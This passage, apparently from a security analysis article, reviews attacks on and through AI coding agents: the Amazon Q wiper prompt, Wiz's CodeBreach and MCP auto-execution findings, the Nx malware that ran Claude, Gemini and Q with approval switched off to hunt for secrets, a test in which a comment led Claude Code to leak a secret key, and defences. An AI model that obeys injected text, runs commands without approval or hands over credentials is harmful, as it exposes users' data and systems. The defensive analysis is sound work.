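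Wiz obtained a matching account and opened a pull request on AWS's software development kit for JavaScript, a library that programs use to communicate with AWS. The pull request fixed a real problem but also brought in code that read an access token from the build system's memory. AWS had strengthened its protection of that memory after the Q attack but missed one process. The token belonged to an automation account with full control of the repository. Wiz used it to make its own account an administrator, which would have let it change the main code directly and approve any pull request. It then stopped and reported the problem. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain this library. The AWS console also contains it.

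AWS received the report on 25 August 2025, six weeks after the planted prompt entered the Q repository. It corrected the lists and cancelled the token within two days, and in September it protected the process it had missed. It also added a CodeBuild setting that requires a maintainer to approve a pull request in a comment before a build starts.

In its January 2026 bulletin, AWS blamed settings in the four projects and wrote that this was "not an issue in the CodeBuild service itself". That is true of the allow-lists, but the unprotected process was part of the service. Wiz warns that the build's memory still holds GitHub credentials, which an attacker who can gain higher privileges on the machine could reach. CodeBreach is strong evidence for Moore's view because it involved no AI system, and a real attacker could have used it to do far more damage than the Q attacker attempted.

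### Flaws in the agents themselves

Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a flaw that Wiz found in the Q extension in April 2026. Q read a settings file in the project folder and started any MCP servers listed there without asking the user. A project's author controls that file, and an MCP server is an ordinary program, so an attacker could run code on a programmer's computer by persuading them to open a project. The program inherited the user's environment variables, stored values that often include cloud credentials. To test this, Wiz built a project whose listed "server" was a command that looked up the current AWS login. When the tester opened the folder and activated Q, the command ran with the user's active AWS login.

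AWS released a fix on 12 May 2026, and Q now shows the command and asks for consent. Wiz says that Q previously didn't check workspace trust, the VS Code feature that asks users whether they trust a folder's authors. But AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says that the attack worked only if the user had trusted the folder when prompted. If so, users could have avoided the attack by declining. But programmers trust a folder so that they can work on it, and that doesn't mean they agree to run a command they have never seen. The bulletin also covers a second flaw, in which a link inside a project could point Q to files outside it.

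Researchers have found similar problems in the AI coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. Wiz also lists two from 2020 and 2021, in VS Code and in an extension for the package store npm, so the mistake is older than coding agents. The attacker didn't have to fool a model, because Q's own program started the server. The flaw therefore gives little support to Koi's argument about agents that work out their own steps, but it does show that agents have given project files a new way to start programs.

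*Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (AWS, 2025) describes flaws that did involve the model. The security blog Embrace The Red showed that hostile text in a file could lead Q to run certain commands without approval, and that one such attack could leak data through internet address lookups. AWS released updates on 17 and 29 July 2025 that made Q ask before running those commands. It made a similar change to Kiro on 1 August, but only for users in supervised mode. The first Q update came out the same day as version 1.84.0, but it could not have stopped the planted prompt, which came with approval already switched off.

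A 2026 test by Microsoft gives Koi better support. It targeted a version of Claude Code that runs inside GitHub's automation service and responds to issues and pull requests. According to MITRE, text worded as a compliance review led Claude to reveal the secret key the service used to pay for the model. Anthropic blocked this route six days after Microsoft reported it. The underlying mistake is the one Moore describes, a build system that handles strangers' submissions while holding credentials. But the agent made that mistake easier to exploit, because the attacker only had to write a persuasive comment and didn't need to get any code to run.

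### The Nx malware reused the Q method

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects with about 6 million installations a week. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that they put commands in the title of a pull request, and an automatic title check ran them with a token that could write to the repository. The attackers used that token to get a second one, which let them publish on npm, from the project's release process. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left older repositories such as Nx's unchanged. Strumpflohner says the malicious versions stayed online for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), who analysed them for StepSecurity, says just over five.

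The malware searched each victim's computer for the command-line tools of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, then ran the ones it found with a prompt and with their approval steps switched off. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* prints the code, and the call to Q uses the same two settings as the code planted in July, which was meant to delete data rather than steal it. In the first version of the prompt, the attackers asked the agent to list files likely to contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets, which the malware then uploaded. No public evidence links the two groups of attackers, and the settings appear in Q's documentation, so the Nx attackers may not have copied them from the earlier attack.

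Kurmi called the Nx attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search for data and steal it. The July code had tried to use such a tool for destruction but failed to start it. LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported that same month, also used AI, but according to MITRE it requested commands from a model hosted online instead of using an agent on the victim's computer. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes the Nx technique as a form of "living off the land", an older practice in which attackers use trusted tools already installed on a machine.

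The agents turned out to be poor accomplices. Wiz collected data from more than a thousand of the 1,700 or so users whose secrets leaked, and found losses at each stage:

- About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools, but only 5% had Q.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Q, which ran on Claude models, behaved similarly.
- Gemini refused less often, but its default restriction to the working folder defeated almost a quarter of its runs.
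- In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI step stole files in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files it took contained fewer than 100 working secrets. The malware's ordinary code was much more effective because it took GitHub and npm tokens directly. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

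These results count against Koi's claim that agents make such attacks far more dangerous, at least with the models of August 2025. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so fewer searches would probably fail today, though models might refuse just as often. The results also suggest that a corrected version of the July wiper would have failed on many machines. Users of the Q extension would have been more likely than Nx's victims to have Q installed, but the model might still have refused, particularly since the prompt openly asked it to delete files and cloud resources.

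### MITRE's classification of the July attack

MITRE added the Q case to its ATLAS catalogue in January 2026, under the title "Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q VS Code Extension". The entry lists seven steps in the attack, ending with launching an agent, using direct prompt injection and destroying data through the agent's tools.

MITRE's category for launching an agent, "Deploy AI Agent", dates from the same week. It covers attackers who start an agent on a victim's system, give it excessive permissions and remove the user from the process. That description fits both the July code and the Nx malware well. MITRE adds that the attacker gives up some control by leaving decisions to the agent, as happened in the Nx attack.

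The catalogue entry wrongly lists a last step in which the prompt caused Q to delete files and cloud resources, even though its own summary quotes AWS's finding that the code failed. The incident therefore doesn't belong in a count of real attacks that destroyed data.

### The fake Claude Code extension in Cursor's store

On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store that the code editor Cursor uses for VS Code extensions. They were available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. Anthropic had not published them, and the attacker did not exploit a flaw in its product.

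As in the Q attack, users received partly broken hostile code through an official channel and under a trusted AI tool's name. Cursor's *Security notice* describes a conventional backdoor that tried to give the attacker permanent remote access to the computer. On most machines a necessary step failed because of errors in the code and a lack of administrator rights, but the extension still installed the attacker's key and sent out details about the computer. Unlike the Q code, the extension contained no instructions for an AI agent, although it posed as one. Moore's remark about bait fits this attack better than the one he was discussing.

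The attacker got in through a series of stolen credentials. Cursor had issued a key to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it, and Fireworks exposed the key. The attacker used it to open a store of records from coding-agent sessions, a few of which still contained credentials. Those credentials gave access to some of Cursor's internal tools, where the attacker eventually found a credential for the extension store. Cursor lists its detection of the intruder before the release of the fake extension, so detection evidently did not prevent the release.

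Cursor handled disclosure better than AWS had. It published a notice on the day of the attack, with instructions for checking and cleaning a computer, but the notice named only one of the two bad versions. AWS had waited almost five days after releasing its fix to disclose the problem.

### Defences at each step of the July attack

The attack could have been stopped at the start if CodeBuild had not run an outsider's code where it could reach a powerful token. Nick Frichette of the monitoring company Datadog told The Stack that companies should check who can submit pull requests and what automation runs on them. Wiz says that untrusted contributions should never start a privileged build. CodeBreach shows that an allow-list is an unreliable way to enforce this rule. Approval by a maintainer is safer, and Strumpflohner says Nx now requires it for builds from all outside contributors. A hurried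 maintainer could still approve a pull request like the one in CodeBreach, which fixed a real problem and hid the hostile code in an added library.

The attacker could not have committed anything with a token that could only read code and report build results. Wiz recommends a separate token for each project, with the fewest possible permissions. Moore emphasises short-lived credentials. These would have helped if the hacker really obtained the token in late June and waited until 13 July to use it, but a thief can also use a token immediately, as the Nx attackers did with the kind GitHub issues for a single automated run. Expiry does more to limit the damage afterwards. Wiz found that almost 90% of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them.

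Branch protection, which makes GitHub reject unreviewed changes to the main code, could have blocked the attacker's commit. But administrators can usually lift the rule, so it would be a weak barrier against a token with administrator rights, like the one in CodeBreach. AWS has not disclosed what the Q token allowed. A check before release could also have caught the change, which was on the main branch for four days. Nx now requires a person to approve every release with a second login step, though that person still has to look at what has changed. Koi suggests watching for builds that download outside files during packaging. This might have caught the July change, but not if the rule trusted AWS's own GitHub address. Missing proof of origin exposed the fake Nx releases, but checking for it would not have helped with version 1.84.0, because AWS's own release process built it.

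Once the extension was on a user's computer, only limits on the agent could have contained the prompt. Asking for approval is not enough, because the program that starts Q can switch it off and because users approve things they shouldn't. In a January 2026 test recorded by MITRE, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned add-on for AI agents, and 16 people ran it within eight hours. Claude Code asked for approval first, but the command contacted an address that looked like the official one. Limits are more useful when the program that starts the agent cannot easily remove them. Gemini's restriction to the working folder stopped some of the Nx malware's searches even though the malware had switched approval off. In the Q attack, read-only cloud credentials would have prevented the cloud deletions, but not the loss of local files. None of these limits would have restricted the extension's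 own code.

Logging can shorten an attack and show who was affected, though it would not have blocked any step. Koi recommends recording the commands that agents run and looking for unusual AWS requests from extensions. After the Nx attack, Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority had not known they were affected. This was partly because the leaked data often appeared under employees' own accounts, outside company logs. Logs can also help attackers. The intruder at Cursor found the first useful credentials in stored records of agent sessions, so companies that keep such records need to remove secrets from them and restrict who can read them.
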